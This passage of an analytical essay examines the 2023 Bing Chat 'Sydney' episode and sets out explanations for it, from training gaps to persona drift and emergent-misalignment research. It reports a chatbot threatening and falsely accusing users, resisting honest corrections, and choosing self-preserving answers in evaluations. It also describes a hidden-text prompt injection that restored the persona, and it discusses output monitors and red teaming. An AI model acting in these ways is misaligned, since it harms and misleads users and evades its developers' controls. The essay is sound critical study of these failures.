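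Hubinger answered that hostility towards customers was surely the failure Microsoft most wanted to avoid. It was also a new failure, since ChatGPT made up sources too but was very hard to provoke into threatening anyone. The critic disagreed, saying that the worst case for Microsoft was a false statement that somebody believed, lost money over and sued about, whereas rude language was bad publicity. Someone else objected that publicity matters quite a lot to a newly launched product.

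Hubinger has the better argument for his own claim, that Bing Chat was worse than ChatGPT in some respect, because a list of invented sources could not have shown that. But the critic was right about the effect on readers. Eleven hostile exchanges in a row don't show how often hostility occurred, and the title's "aggressively" can easily suggest an attacker with a purpose. The two kinds of failure also overlapped more than either of them acknowledged. When Bing Chat called the journalist Benj Edwards a liar and a fraud, it was being hostile and also stating a falsehood that someone might have believed.

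A user on OpenAI's community forum raised a different objection to the title, in a thread that repeated the words *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. The user called it somewhat incorrect because Bing Chat had merely not been "potty trained" as extensively as ChatGPT. This confuses a cause with a description. If Microsoft had trained the model too little for it to behave as the company wanted, insufficient training would explain why it was misaligned in the loose sense.

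### The guess that RLHF was missing

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave a much more developed version of that forum user's idea in a long comment, suggesting that Bing Chat had not gone through OpenAI's RLHF at all. Willison brought the guess to a wider audience on 19 February in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, and said that it fitted some of his own suspicions. On this account, Microsoft licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before it had received the kind of safety training used for ChatGPT, and rushed it out to get ahead of Google. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason not to share its years of user feedback and paid human ratings.

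Microsoft would still have had to turn the model into an assistant, and Branwen thought it had used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The difference between the two methods could explain much of Sydney's behavior. If the assistant is polite in every example, the model learns only how to continue conversations in which it has been polite. If it does produce a rude line in use, it falls back on what it learned from the internet, where one rude line usually leads to another.

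RLHF instead trains the model on replies it has written itself. When the model slips, training can penalise both the slip and what follows, so the model gets some practice at recovering. Branwen thought this matched how the two products differed, since ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner while Bing Chat strayed further and further from its own.

Bing Chat's repetitiveness also fits this explanation. Base models often get stuck in loops, and human raters presumably mark loops down. The repeated phrases in Roose's transcript look more like the output of a model that raters had not penalised for repetition.

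Branwen's other evidence was less direct. In Microsoft's launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering for new models, said her team had used the model to play hostile users in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing, and then to label where Bing had gone wrong. She mentioned fine-tuning but not RLHF. This omission is weak evidence, because a launch talk is meant to reassure customers and may well leave out the name of a training method. Branwen also thought Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF process after ChatGPT's success. He acknowledged that the company had seen the new model in the summer of 2022, which would give it about six months, but he considered even that too short.

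The clearest statement from inside Microsoft is ambiguous about when the company began using RLHF. On 1 March Mikhail Parakhin, an executive who worked on Bing, mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" while explaining on Twitter how the chatbot's new conversation modes differed. Branwen took this as a sign that Microsoft had only just started using RLHF. It could equally mean that Microsoft had used it from the beginning and now had several versions.

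### A stronger model, released early

Many people suspected that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, another essay from those weeks, argued that the quality of the chatbot's writing showed it was much smarter than ChatGPT, and that the model was likely GPT-4. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been using an early version of it.

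The word "early" leaves open how much training Microsoft's version of GPT-4 had received, since the finished model had more. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 without this further training. Branwen then declared his guess confirmed. The report supports his view that the model was unfinished and that Microsoft released it in haste. But the Journal didn't report that the missing training was RLHF, or that Microsoft's version had received none, so his more specific claim remains a plausible guess.

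The confirmation also showed that Hubinger was right about half of his scary hypothesis, that the model was new and more capable. For the other half, that such failures are harder to remove from larger models, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, the Anthropic paper he had worked on. It reports how models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF answered test questions. Commenters on his post pointed to the results for self-preservation. Without any RLHF, the smaller models chose the answer that favoured their own survival about half the time, the rate expected by chance, while the larger ones did so about 60 per cent of the time.

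A rise from 50 to 60 per cent on a questionnaire is very different from threatening a student. The same paper is also hard to reconcile with several of the explanations that people drew from it. It found that more RLHF went with more of these self-preserving answers, which fits poorly with the idea that Bing Chat behaved badly because it lacked RLHF. It also found that larger models tended to be sycophantic, repeating users' opinions back to them, whereas Bing Chat told users they were wrong about what year it was. One commenter tried to reproduce the sycophancy result on OpenAI's models and found it in some of the RLHF-trained models but none of the base models. If that pattern held for Bing Chat, its quarrelsomeness would be weak evidence for Branwen's view.

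OpenAI's release of the finished GPT-4 in ChatGPT in March is some evidence against the idea that size alone was enough to cause the failures. GPT-4 did not become notorious there for threatening people, so a model of that class could behave much better than Bing Chat had. However, Hubinger had only suggested that the failures would be harder to remove, and the comparison can't show how much work that took OpenAI.

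### Had Microsoft trained it to resist correction?

Hubinger's readers discussed another possible cause less. Microsoft knew that users would try prompt injection and feed the chatbot false corrections, so it may have fine-tuned the model to resist both. One commenter suspected that this training also made the model resist honest corrections.

The *Avatar* argument fits this explanation well. A user who insists that it is 2023 looks much like a user who insists that he is an OpenAI developer. If the model had learned to treat both as manipulation, its suspicion of the user's phone would be a by-product of a security measure.

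Of all the explanations, this one would also come closest to misalignment in the strict sense. The model would have learned an aim that its makers did not intend in that form, something like "don't let the user change my position", and carried it from one situation to another. The same commenter also suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had only imitated dialogues and had picked up stubbornness from stubborn people. The screenshots would look almost the same under either explanation. Telling the two apart would require the training data, which neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published.

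### How a long conversation strengthens a character

The possible causes described so far arose before the launch, but the conversations themselves also contributed, as Microsoft acknowledged when it blamed very long chats for the chatbot's tone.

Suppose the model has only the text so far to infer whether the assistant's character is polite or resentful. At the start, a polite character is far more probable, at odds of perhaps 100 to 1. If a resentful character is three times as likely as a polite one to write a certain kind of line, then by Bayes' rule five such lines multiply the odds of resentment by $3^5 = 243$, from 1:100 to about 2.4:1. Since the assistant's own replies are part of the text, every resentful line it writes makes the next one more likely.

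The numbers are invented, and a real network may not do any such calculation. Successive lines in a real conversation also aren't independent, so their odds would not simply multiply. But the sketch explains why a persona could seem stable and then change quickly, and why starting a new chat removed the problem. It also fits the repeated declarations of love in Roose's conversation.

Conversation length can't be the whole explanation, though. Bing Chat became defensive with O'Brien after only a few questions, and the *Avatar* argument started with the second or third message. In von Hagen's case, the provoking text was short and came from a web search. A long conversation amplifies a tendency, so something else must explain the tendency itself.

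### The role-play account

General readers mostly met one explanation, that Bing Chat was imitating people. The news agency AFP and Steven Levy of Wired both explained briefly that the chatbot had learned from human writing and so reproduced the anger and affection in it. Later in 2023, Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea in a scholarly paper. They add that, strictly speaking, the chatbot maintains a range of possible characters, which gradually narrows during the conversation. Their version is more useful because it predicts that the same model will behave differently when the context changes, as Bing Chat did when Roose asked about rakes.

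The account is also a reason not to take the replies at face value. After Bing Chat insulted Edwards, he criticized the people responsible for the product and did not accuse the chatbot of malice. In a tweet that he later deleted, and that Willison preserved in his notes on the episode, Edwards wrote that it was "deeply manipulative to give people the impression that Bing Chat has emotions".

But imitation of people doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since ChatGPT had also learned from human writing. One commenter on Hubinger's post disputed the view that users had simply coaxed the chatbot into misbehaving, pointing out that the same prompts would produce nothing similar in ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. To make those chatbots sound malicious, a user more or less had to ask for an evil character. With Bing Chat, it was often enough to criticise it or mention prompt injection, and its reactions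 were recognisably similar whoever the user was. He concluded that users were provoking a character that was already there.

That argument is strong, although nobody had run the prompts on all three systems in a controlled way. It is compatible with the role-play account, but it implies that much of Sydney's character came from the model or the system prompt, and that users' messages triggered it. The role-play account describes what kind of thing Sydney was. Explaining why Bing Chat produced Sydney so readily when ChatGPT did not still requires some difference in how the companies built them, and the best candidates are the early version of GPT-4 and the hurried fine-tuning.

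### Does mimicry make the behaviour harmless?

People who accept the role-play account sometimes conclude that there was nothing to worry about. They argue that if Bing Chat was only playing a part, its threats were no more dangerous than a stage villain's.

Bing Chat had no means of acting on the threats it made in February 2023, but one small experiment tested whether the hostile character would do harm when it could. A commenter proposed telling Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, and then provoking it by talking about prompt injection. Someone tried this in about five conversations. Bing Chat often sounded annoyed, sometimes sounded betrayed, and broke off the conversation, but it never wrote the name. Five attempts are very few, and Bing Chat's rules about harmful content may have been enough to stop it. Still, the result suggests that an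 angry tone did not automatically lead to harmful action.

The stage comparison fails for a different reason. An actor's lines have no consequences because the theatre is set up that way, with a prop gun and other actors who know the script. A chatbot's readers have no script to go by, so they may believe a false accusation like the one against Edwards.

The problem is more serious once software carries out what the model writes. Researchers had already connected language models to robots. The model wrote a plan in words, and another program turned each step into movement. In such a system, the sentence "hurt this person" would be an instruction. It makes no difference to the person whether the model wanted to hurt them or was continuing a story in which a robot does. We also have some reason to expect actions to follow the words, because a model trained to continue text consistently will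 tend to follow a threat with whatever a character who had made it would do next. Shanahan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about chatbots with access to tools.

The commenter who raised the robot example admitted that a plot the model writes out in plain language should be fairly easy to catch, because a second model could read every plan and block the bad ones. He expected this check to become less reliable as the systems got more capable, and he doubted that companies would always pay for it, since running a second model on everything roughly doubles the computing cost.

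### Experiments on personas in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since run experiments on how a model's persona shifts. None of them tested the system Microsoft released in 2023, so their results can show that a proposed cause could produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Bing Chat.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors is the most relevant to changes within a conversation. Its researchers had a model answer the same questions under instructions to display a trait, such as malice, and under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the network's internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to the trait. When they shifted the network's activity along that direction, its replies showed more of the trait. They could also measure how far a prompt had moved the model in that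 direction before it replied. These results support the role-play account and the explanation from long conversations. They also support explanations based on training, since fine-tuning moved models along the same directions.

Researchers studying emergent misalignment found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour often made it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, the training data was computer code with security holes, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers an explanation. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant in other contexts.

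If this is right, a modest amount of unsuitable dialogue in Bing Chat's fine-tuning could have made it behave badly on topics far beyond those the dialogue covered. That would support both Branwen's suspicion that Microsoft had used data from its older chatbots and the commenter's view that training against manipulation was to blame. It also complicates the idea that Bing Chat simply needed more training, because the wrong kind of fine-tuning can make a model worse.

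In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked whether models damaged in this way have one coherent bad character. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on six sets of bad examples: insecure code, and poor advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. Each resulting model answered 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities. Another language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and anything above 3 counted as harmful. In a separate test of 150 trials, each model read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and had to choose which one it more closely resembled.

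| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Trials in which the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, extreme sports, medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All six models behaved badly. Three described themselves as bad, while the other three picked the aligned description every time. The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. When its own answer was highly harmful, the finance model picked it 99 per cent of the time, and the insecure-code model only 14 per cent. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time. A shorter set of tests on a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced a similar split.

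The percentages for harmful answers are higher than the rate an ordinary user would see, because they count the worst of ten attempts at each question. If a model gave a harmful answer one time in ten, then on average 65 per cent of the questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model looked less harmful in a single run, and they warn that testing with few samples can miss the problem. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot with a million testers, where behaviour too rare for most of them ever to see will still occur every day.

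The more important result for Sydney is that a model's description of itself can differ from its behaviour. Both the popular picture of Sydney and some of the specialists' worries relied heavily on what the chatbot wrote about itself. But Bing Chat told the *Avatar* user that it had been "a good Bing" while it was insulting him, much as the insecure-code model might have done, and told Roose about a destructive shadow self when he asked for one. Neither statement was a reliable guide to how it would treat the next person. In a preliminary analysis of their models' internals, Weckauff and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the network. They suggest that a model that calls itself misaligned may only be answering as a malicious character would, without any access to its own internal state.

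They also fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious and have feelings. Models trained on these examples before the bad advice on finance, medicine or sports rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, but their share of harmful answers was about the same. When the examples came after the bad advice, both self-rated misalignment and the share of harmful answers fell. Examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claims of consciousness may have had little to do with the improvement.

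## Microsoft's limits on the chatbot and the complaints before its launch

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke to Roose on 15 February, the day after the conversation. He said he was glad it was happening in the open, because such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mollman reported that Scott also said Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations, which it did two days later.

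### Why Microsoft blamed long conversations

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first seven days of testing, Microsoft wrote that Bing Chat could become repetitive or go off its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft wrote that most people would not run into the second problem because it took "a lot of prompting".

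The second cause is close to the role-play account. It fits Roose's shadow-self questions well but fits the *Avatar* argument badly, because that argument began with an ordinary query. "Confuse" also describes the love talk poorly, because Bing Chat followed Roose's sentences closely enough to use them against him.

Microsoft also wrote in the post that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for "social entertainment", even though its system prompt told the model to be entertaining and engaging. If the company did not expect people to chat for fun, it would have had little reason to test two-hour conversations of that kind.

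### What the five-turn cap changed

On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day. Its announcement, a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, defines a turn as one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing Chat prompted the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon cleared the context, and the next conversation began again from the system prompt.

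Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an April document on the company's safety measures, lists what the model received before each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt, which Microsoft calls the metaprompt. The cap limited the recent conversation to at most four earlier exchanges, which left little room for a persona to develop. Under the cap, Roose's 61 messages would have taken thirteen sessions over two days.

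But the cap did not change the model's parameters, so the model would have been as likely as before to continue the same long conversation in the same way.

The cap also did little about outbursts that came early, such as the *Avatar* argument and the quarrel with O'Brien.

Microsoft defended the limit by saying that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. That small share could still be many conversations, such as 1,000 out of 100,000. Long conversations were therefore an uncommon but normal use of the product, and Microsoft could have expected them.

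### The refusal to discuss feelings

Within a week of the cap, Bing Chat had also stopped talking about itself. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it replied with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", according to Mollman.

Microsoft had changed the system prompt to instruct the model to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. The rules that leaked in the first week did not cover disagreements, so the change filled a gap. But the new rules were still only text in the context, so the model could break them as it had broken the old ones.

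The refusal, "I prefer not to", unfortunately presents a company's policy as the chatbot's own wish. "Microsoft does not allow this topic" would have been more accurate. A reader who already suspected that Sydney was hiding something could easily take the refusal as confirmation.

The other layer was a set of filters, which, like the cap, left the model itself unchanged. Microsoft's April document describes classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories and flag possible harm in a user's message or in a reply. When a classifier flagged something, the software could withhold the reply, send the user to ordinary search, or change the topic. This supports the explanation that a filter removed the answers in Roose's chat, and filtering probably accounts for the "fun fact" about Cap'n Crunch too.

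### How Microsoft relaxed the limit

Users complained about the cap, and Microsoft promised to bring back longer chats "responsibly". Tom's Hardware reported the first increase, to six turns, four days after the cap began. On 8 March, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi announced a limit of ten turns on Twitter, in a post that Digital Trends reproduced. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported a limit of twenty by the end of that month, and Microsoft eventually allowed thirty.

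| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Daily limit | Enough turns to reach Roose's shadow-self question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | No |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | No |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | No |
| End of March | 20 | 200 | Yes |
| Later | 30 | 300 | Yes |

By the end of March, users could therefore have a conversation as long as the first part of Roose's, but even the thirty-turn limit would have ended his before the chatbot declared its love.

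Mehdi said that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given Microsoft the confidence to allow longer chats, but he gave no figures. Microsoft may well have improved the model itself by then, since Parakhin had mentioned differently fine-tuned versions a week earlier. But it was also using new instructions and filters, so people outside the company could not tell which change had made longer chats safer. To find out whether the model's tendencies had changed, Microsoft would have had to run the old and new models through the same long conversations with the same system prompt and no filter.

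One outsider, Cristiano Giardina, got past the restrictions by building a website called Bring Sydney Back, which contained instructions in a font colour that human visitors could not see. Bing Chat read the hidden text and answered as Sydney. This shows that the new rules were as open to prompt injection as the old ones. It is weaker evidence that the hostile tendency had survived, because the hidden text asked for the character, and a capable language model can play most characters on request.

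### What "lobotomized" implied

Many users were furious about the restrictions. Some called the product useless, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney, a word that news stories then repeated. A few believed Sydney had been sentient.

A lobotomy is an operation that cuts connections in the front of a patient's brain, and it often left patients passive and dulled. Calling Microsoft's limits a lobotomy therefore implies that Sydney had a mind and that Microsoft destroyed part of it. The measures Microsoft announced on 17 February instead ended conversations sooner, much as a radio station might limit callers to two minutes, which would give them less time to become angry on air.

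The complaint was partly reasonable. Five turns were too few for planning a trip or working through a difficult question, and people who had enjoyed a lively chatbot had lost something. If Microsoft later fine-tuned the model to be duller, it changed something inside the network, and "lobotomized" would be a crude metaphor for that. But the users who used the word in February were reacting to the limits and the refusals.

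The word "lobotomy" also changed who seemed to have been harmed. Bing Chat had threatened von Hagen and claimed that O'Brien was connected to a murder, but the lobotomy stories treated the chatbot as the victim and Microsoft as the offender for restricting it. Someone who read only those stories would have been unlikely to ask why Microsoft had released the chatbot in that condition.

### The complaint of November 2022

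On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic pointed to a complaint on Microsoft's support forum.

A user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, about a chatbot that the post called Sidney. Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen, and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it allegedly called the user "either delusional or paranoid".

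The post and its date are documented. Matsakis also found a second user in the thread, who wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative who asked whether the problem had to do with Bing. Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chat feature named Sydney in India.

The chatbot's purported words come from text that Gupta supplied, which Mollman could not independently confirm. When he asked Microsoft about the exchange, the company did not comment and directed him to Ribas's blog post.

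The chatbot's alleged replies from November 2022 are probably genuine. A hoaxer could not have copied their style from the famous February screenshots, which did not yet exist, and ChatGPT was still a week from release. The replies have the same short, repetitive sentences as the later ones, and, as in later quarrels, the chatbot insulted a user who criticised it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his newsletter that he had first suspected a hoax, then decided that it wasn't one.

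If the exchange is genuine, search results about Sydney's outbursts cannot have prompted it, because there were no articles about them online in November. In that case, something in the model or its instructions must already have made such replies fairly easy to produce.

Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, which seems fair, since a large company receives many complaints and can easily overlook one. But the person whose job was to answer this complaint did not know what Sidney was, so Microsoft had made an experimental chatbot available to the public without telling its support staff how to recognise a complaint about it.

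### Could Microsoft have found the problem in the lab?

The November complaint does not quite contradict Scott. Gupta was a member of the public, so the problem did, literally, turn up outside the lab. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, critically quotes Mehdi making the same argument to Axios the following February: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." But Microsoft was already testing the chatbot in public by November. If Gupta's account is true, that test revealed the problem before the launch, but nobody who could act on it noticed.

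"Impossible" is also too strong. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand turns hostile. A hundred test conversations would probably miss it, but the chance of seeing at least one case in 3,000 is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

Microsoft had the means to run that many, since Sarah Bird's team had already simulated thousands of conversations before the launch. The company also employed red teams, testers who deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Some began working on GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, before it had safeguards, and others later attacked Bing Chat.

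The calculation assumes that the tests resemble what real users do, and Microsoft's testing may have fallen short here. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content, and the model playing the user followed them. Microsoft's examples of the harms it measured are jailbreaks, harmful content and claims that the search results don't support. Sulking, or telling a customer that he has not been a good user, would hardly count as any of these. Microsoft wrote in its April document that it learned about the effect of very long sessions "during the preview period", which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered them properly.

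Scott had some reason to expect this kind of trouble. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within a day after users provoked it into racist and sexist posts. Earlier in February 2023 Scott had called Tay a catalysing event, after which the company had to solve such problems to avoid repeating its mistakes. The technical fault was different, because Tay learned from its users in a way that Bing Chat did not. But Microsoft should have learned from Tay that people will provoke a public chatbot for entertainment.

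Microsoft also deserves some credit. Matsakis presented the opposite view, citing the company's 27-page standard for responsible AI and a statement by its president, Brad Smith, that its researchers had studied the technology's potential harms before the launch. Microsoft also released the chatbot through a waiting list, which limited how many people could receive a bad reply. However, the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported that Microsoft was already bringing the chatbot to phones five days after imposing the cap.

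### The tests in India and who approved them

In February 2023, Microsoft answered questions about India with its statement about "earlier models". Digital Trends received a version of it after asking specifically about tests between November and January. The statement accurately described the tests that began in 2020 but did not identify the model Microsoft was testing in India in late 2022.

Keach Hagey offered an answer in a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article taken from her book on OpenAI. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. An independent member of OpenAI's board of directors learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the article, says that Altman had failed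 to tell the directors about the test, and that he told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Hagey presents these events as one reason the directors came to distrust Altman, whom they briefly removed in November 2023.

The safety board was the Deployment Safety Board, through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models before release. In a later document on its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4. This is compatible with Hagey's account if the review came after the test in India, but that timing would be a poor defence because the document describes a review that takes place in advance.

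Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for advanced AI, gave the same account under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that she testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model did not pose a huge risk. She objected because she thought the companies needed safety processes they could rely on as the technology became more powerful.

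Hagey's article and Campbell's testimony make it likely that the unapproved test took place, though both rely on people from OpenAI, who may have heard of it from the same colleagues. Neither connects the test to Gupta. The chatbot called Sidney may have been running that November on GPT-4, which Microsoft had first seen in the summer, or on an older model. It is also uncertain whether a review would have stopped anything, since a board looking for dangerous capabilities might have approved a chatbot that was merely rude.

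### A story about a character, or about a release

*Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, an essay by Alberto Romero in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, blamed Microsoft for the episode, calling it "blatant business negligence". Romero argued that Microsoft had released the product before it was ready and then applied a superficial fix to a serious problem that was hard to solve. He was struck that AI ethicists, safety researchers and technology journalists, who seldom agree, all thought Microsoft had done a bad job.

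Agreement among critics does not establish that Microsoft was negligent, meaning that it failed to take the care a sensible company would. The evidence for the charge is fairly good. Microsoft knew from Tay that users provoke chatbots, a complaint had appeared on its own forum, and OpenAI had reportedly warned it about the release. Its red teams and waiting list count against the charge, because a wholly careless company would have had neither. Romero's term "band-aid" describes the February measures well, since they made the problem less visible without fixing the model. They were still sensible first steps, because retraining takes longer than changing a limit.

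Romero's argument does not depend on whether Sydney wanted anything. This is its main advantage over the popular picture, in which the chatbot had a hidden self that nobody could have foreseen and Microsoft was almost a bystander. If Sydney was a product with a fault that a user had apparently reported in November, the important questions are who read the report, who approved the launch, and what they knew. These questions are no less pressing if the chatbot was playing a role, because a company has to test the characters its chatbot can play.

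Several journalists did ask them, including Mollman, Matsakis and The Verge's reporters. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai wrote that Microsoft "may have been aware" of the problems. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* said the complaints cast doubt on whether it was ethical for Microsoft to release the chatbot so early.

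The failure of testing was public within about a week of Roose's column. But the Sydney persona had already appeared on the front page of The New York Times, and it shaped even the articles about testing, presumably because editors expected more people to click on a menacing chatbot than on a missed support ticket. Mollman's headline quoted "You are irrelevant and doomed" and mentioned a "dark side", Matsakis's called the chatbot "rogue", and Windows Central's called it "deranged".

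Matsakis wanted companies to disclose how they had built and tested their chatbots. She did not think they had to withdraw every chatbot that misbehaved or censor all its stranger replies. She noted that Microsoft had not initially revealed the tests in India or what it had learned from them, even though transparency was one of its published principles.

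## How the coverage entered the training data of later models

Microsoft could not withdraw the articles and transcripts that newspapers and users had published about Sydney. Developers collect much of the text for training language models from the web, so this material could reach models that other companies built later. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Kevin Roose that when a text on the internet "gets memorized, it's memorialized in the language model".

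### How a model learns a character it never played

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next token in each passage more probable. If many passages show a chatbot called Sydney complaining about its rules and declaring its love, the name Sydney in a prompt will make similar lines more probable. The model can then write new ones, much as a model trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories can write a new deduction for Holmes. It needs no record of Bing Chat's conversations beyond what people published.

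Gwern Branwen, who had guessed that Bing Chat lacked RLHF, predicted early on that the coverage would enter the training data of later models. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he writes that Sydney is now as real to a language model as President Biden or the Easter Bunny.

The published record was a skewed sample of what Bing Chat wrote. Branwen points out that much of the original text exists only in screenshots, which a model trained only on text cannot read. The New York Times had published Roose's transcript as text, so his conversation probably had more influence in training than the many exchanges people posted as images. News stories were also text, including those that had dropped the "if" from the shadow-self speech, so a later model could learn the popular impression of Sydney along with its actual replies.

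### Llama 3.1 speaks as Sydney

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* placed it in the same class as GPT-4. According to the newsletter post *Llama Llama 3 405B*, Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, with a cutoff at the end of 2023. All the coverage from February 2023 was therefore old enough to be included. Meta published both the base model and a version fine-tuned as an assistant.

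On 2 August, the Twitter user xlr8harder showed that the base model could speak as Sydney and rant about Kevin Roose. The next day, xlr8harder's chat demo *sydney* (2024) went up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face so that other people could talk to the character.

The base model suits this demonstration because nobody has fine-tuned it to act as a polite assistant. The newsletter issue *AI 76 Six Shorts Stories About OpenAI* reports that Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, found it alarming how easily Llama could simulate Sydney "with zero examples given". Since the prompt contained none of Sydney's lines to copy, the style must have come from training, which is good evidence that Llama had learned from the coverage. A single copy of Roose's transcript would make up only about a billionth of 15 trillion tokens, but there were many copies and retellings, and Branwen adds that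 very large models learn a good deal from few examples.

The newsletter's author did not share the alarm. He hadn't predicted this particular case, but he saw no reason to expect a base model to behave differently. His view is the stronger one, since a model that can imitate presidents and cartoon characters should be able to imitate a chatbot that was on the front page of The New York Times.

Llama came from a different company and had no part in Bing Chat's conversation with Roose, so the rant was not a grudge carried over from that exchange. In the transcript, apart from one quarrel, Sydney mostly expresses love for Roose. Anger at him fits better with the story people told afterwards, in which his column led Microsoft to restrict the chatbot. Llama's version of Sydney seems to have come partly from what Bing Chat wrote and partly from how people later portrayed it online.

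Four days after the demonstration, the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Branwen saw reactions like this as a reason to doubt that warning shots work. He thought people find a harmless failure funny, get used to it, and then dismiss it when it reappears, since a model trained on the web would of course know who Sydney is. He may be right about how people react, but in this case it was reasonable to dismiss the failure. The demonstration showed that a model had learned a character, but gave no evidence that it would act like that character unless asked.

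### Roose's reputation among chatbots

The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* summarises Roose's article of 30 August 2024. Roose had found that chatbots gave unflattering accounts of him, and he theorised that developers had trained them on coverage of his conversation with Bing Chat. He thought the systems had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot and, in his words, "saw me as a threat."

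The first part of that theory is plausible, but the "other words" part adds a claim that doesn't follow from it. A model can learn that two names occur together in hostile text without representing either of them as a danger to itself. Futurism's *Shady Firms Manipulating Chatbots* repeated Roose's interpretation when it reported that many chatbots "already don't like" him.

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer who writes critically about AI, mocked the idea that the models were judging Roose for what he had done to Sydney. He thought they were repeating the internet's most common response to Roose's name, which he said was "I hate that guy". He offered no count of such responses, and a language model can produce much more than the most common one. Still, his explanation requires fewer assumptions. It is also compatible with most of Roose's explanation, since some people who wrote angrily about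 Roose were presumably angry about Sydney.

The Decoder mentions a case in which Microsoft's Copilot, the later name of Bing Chat, accused the court reporter Martin Bernklau of crimes he had spent years reporting on. His name had appeared next to those crimes in many articles, and the system apparently turned the association into an accusation. This explanation does not require Copilot to have had a motive, such as regarding Bernklau as a threat.

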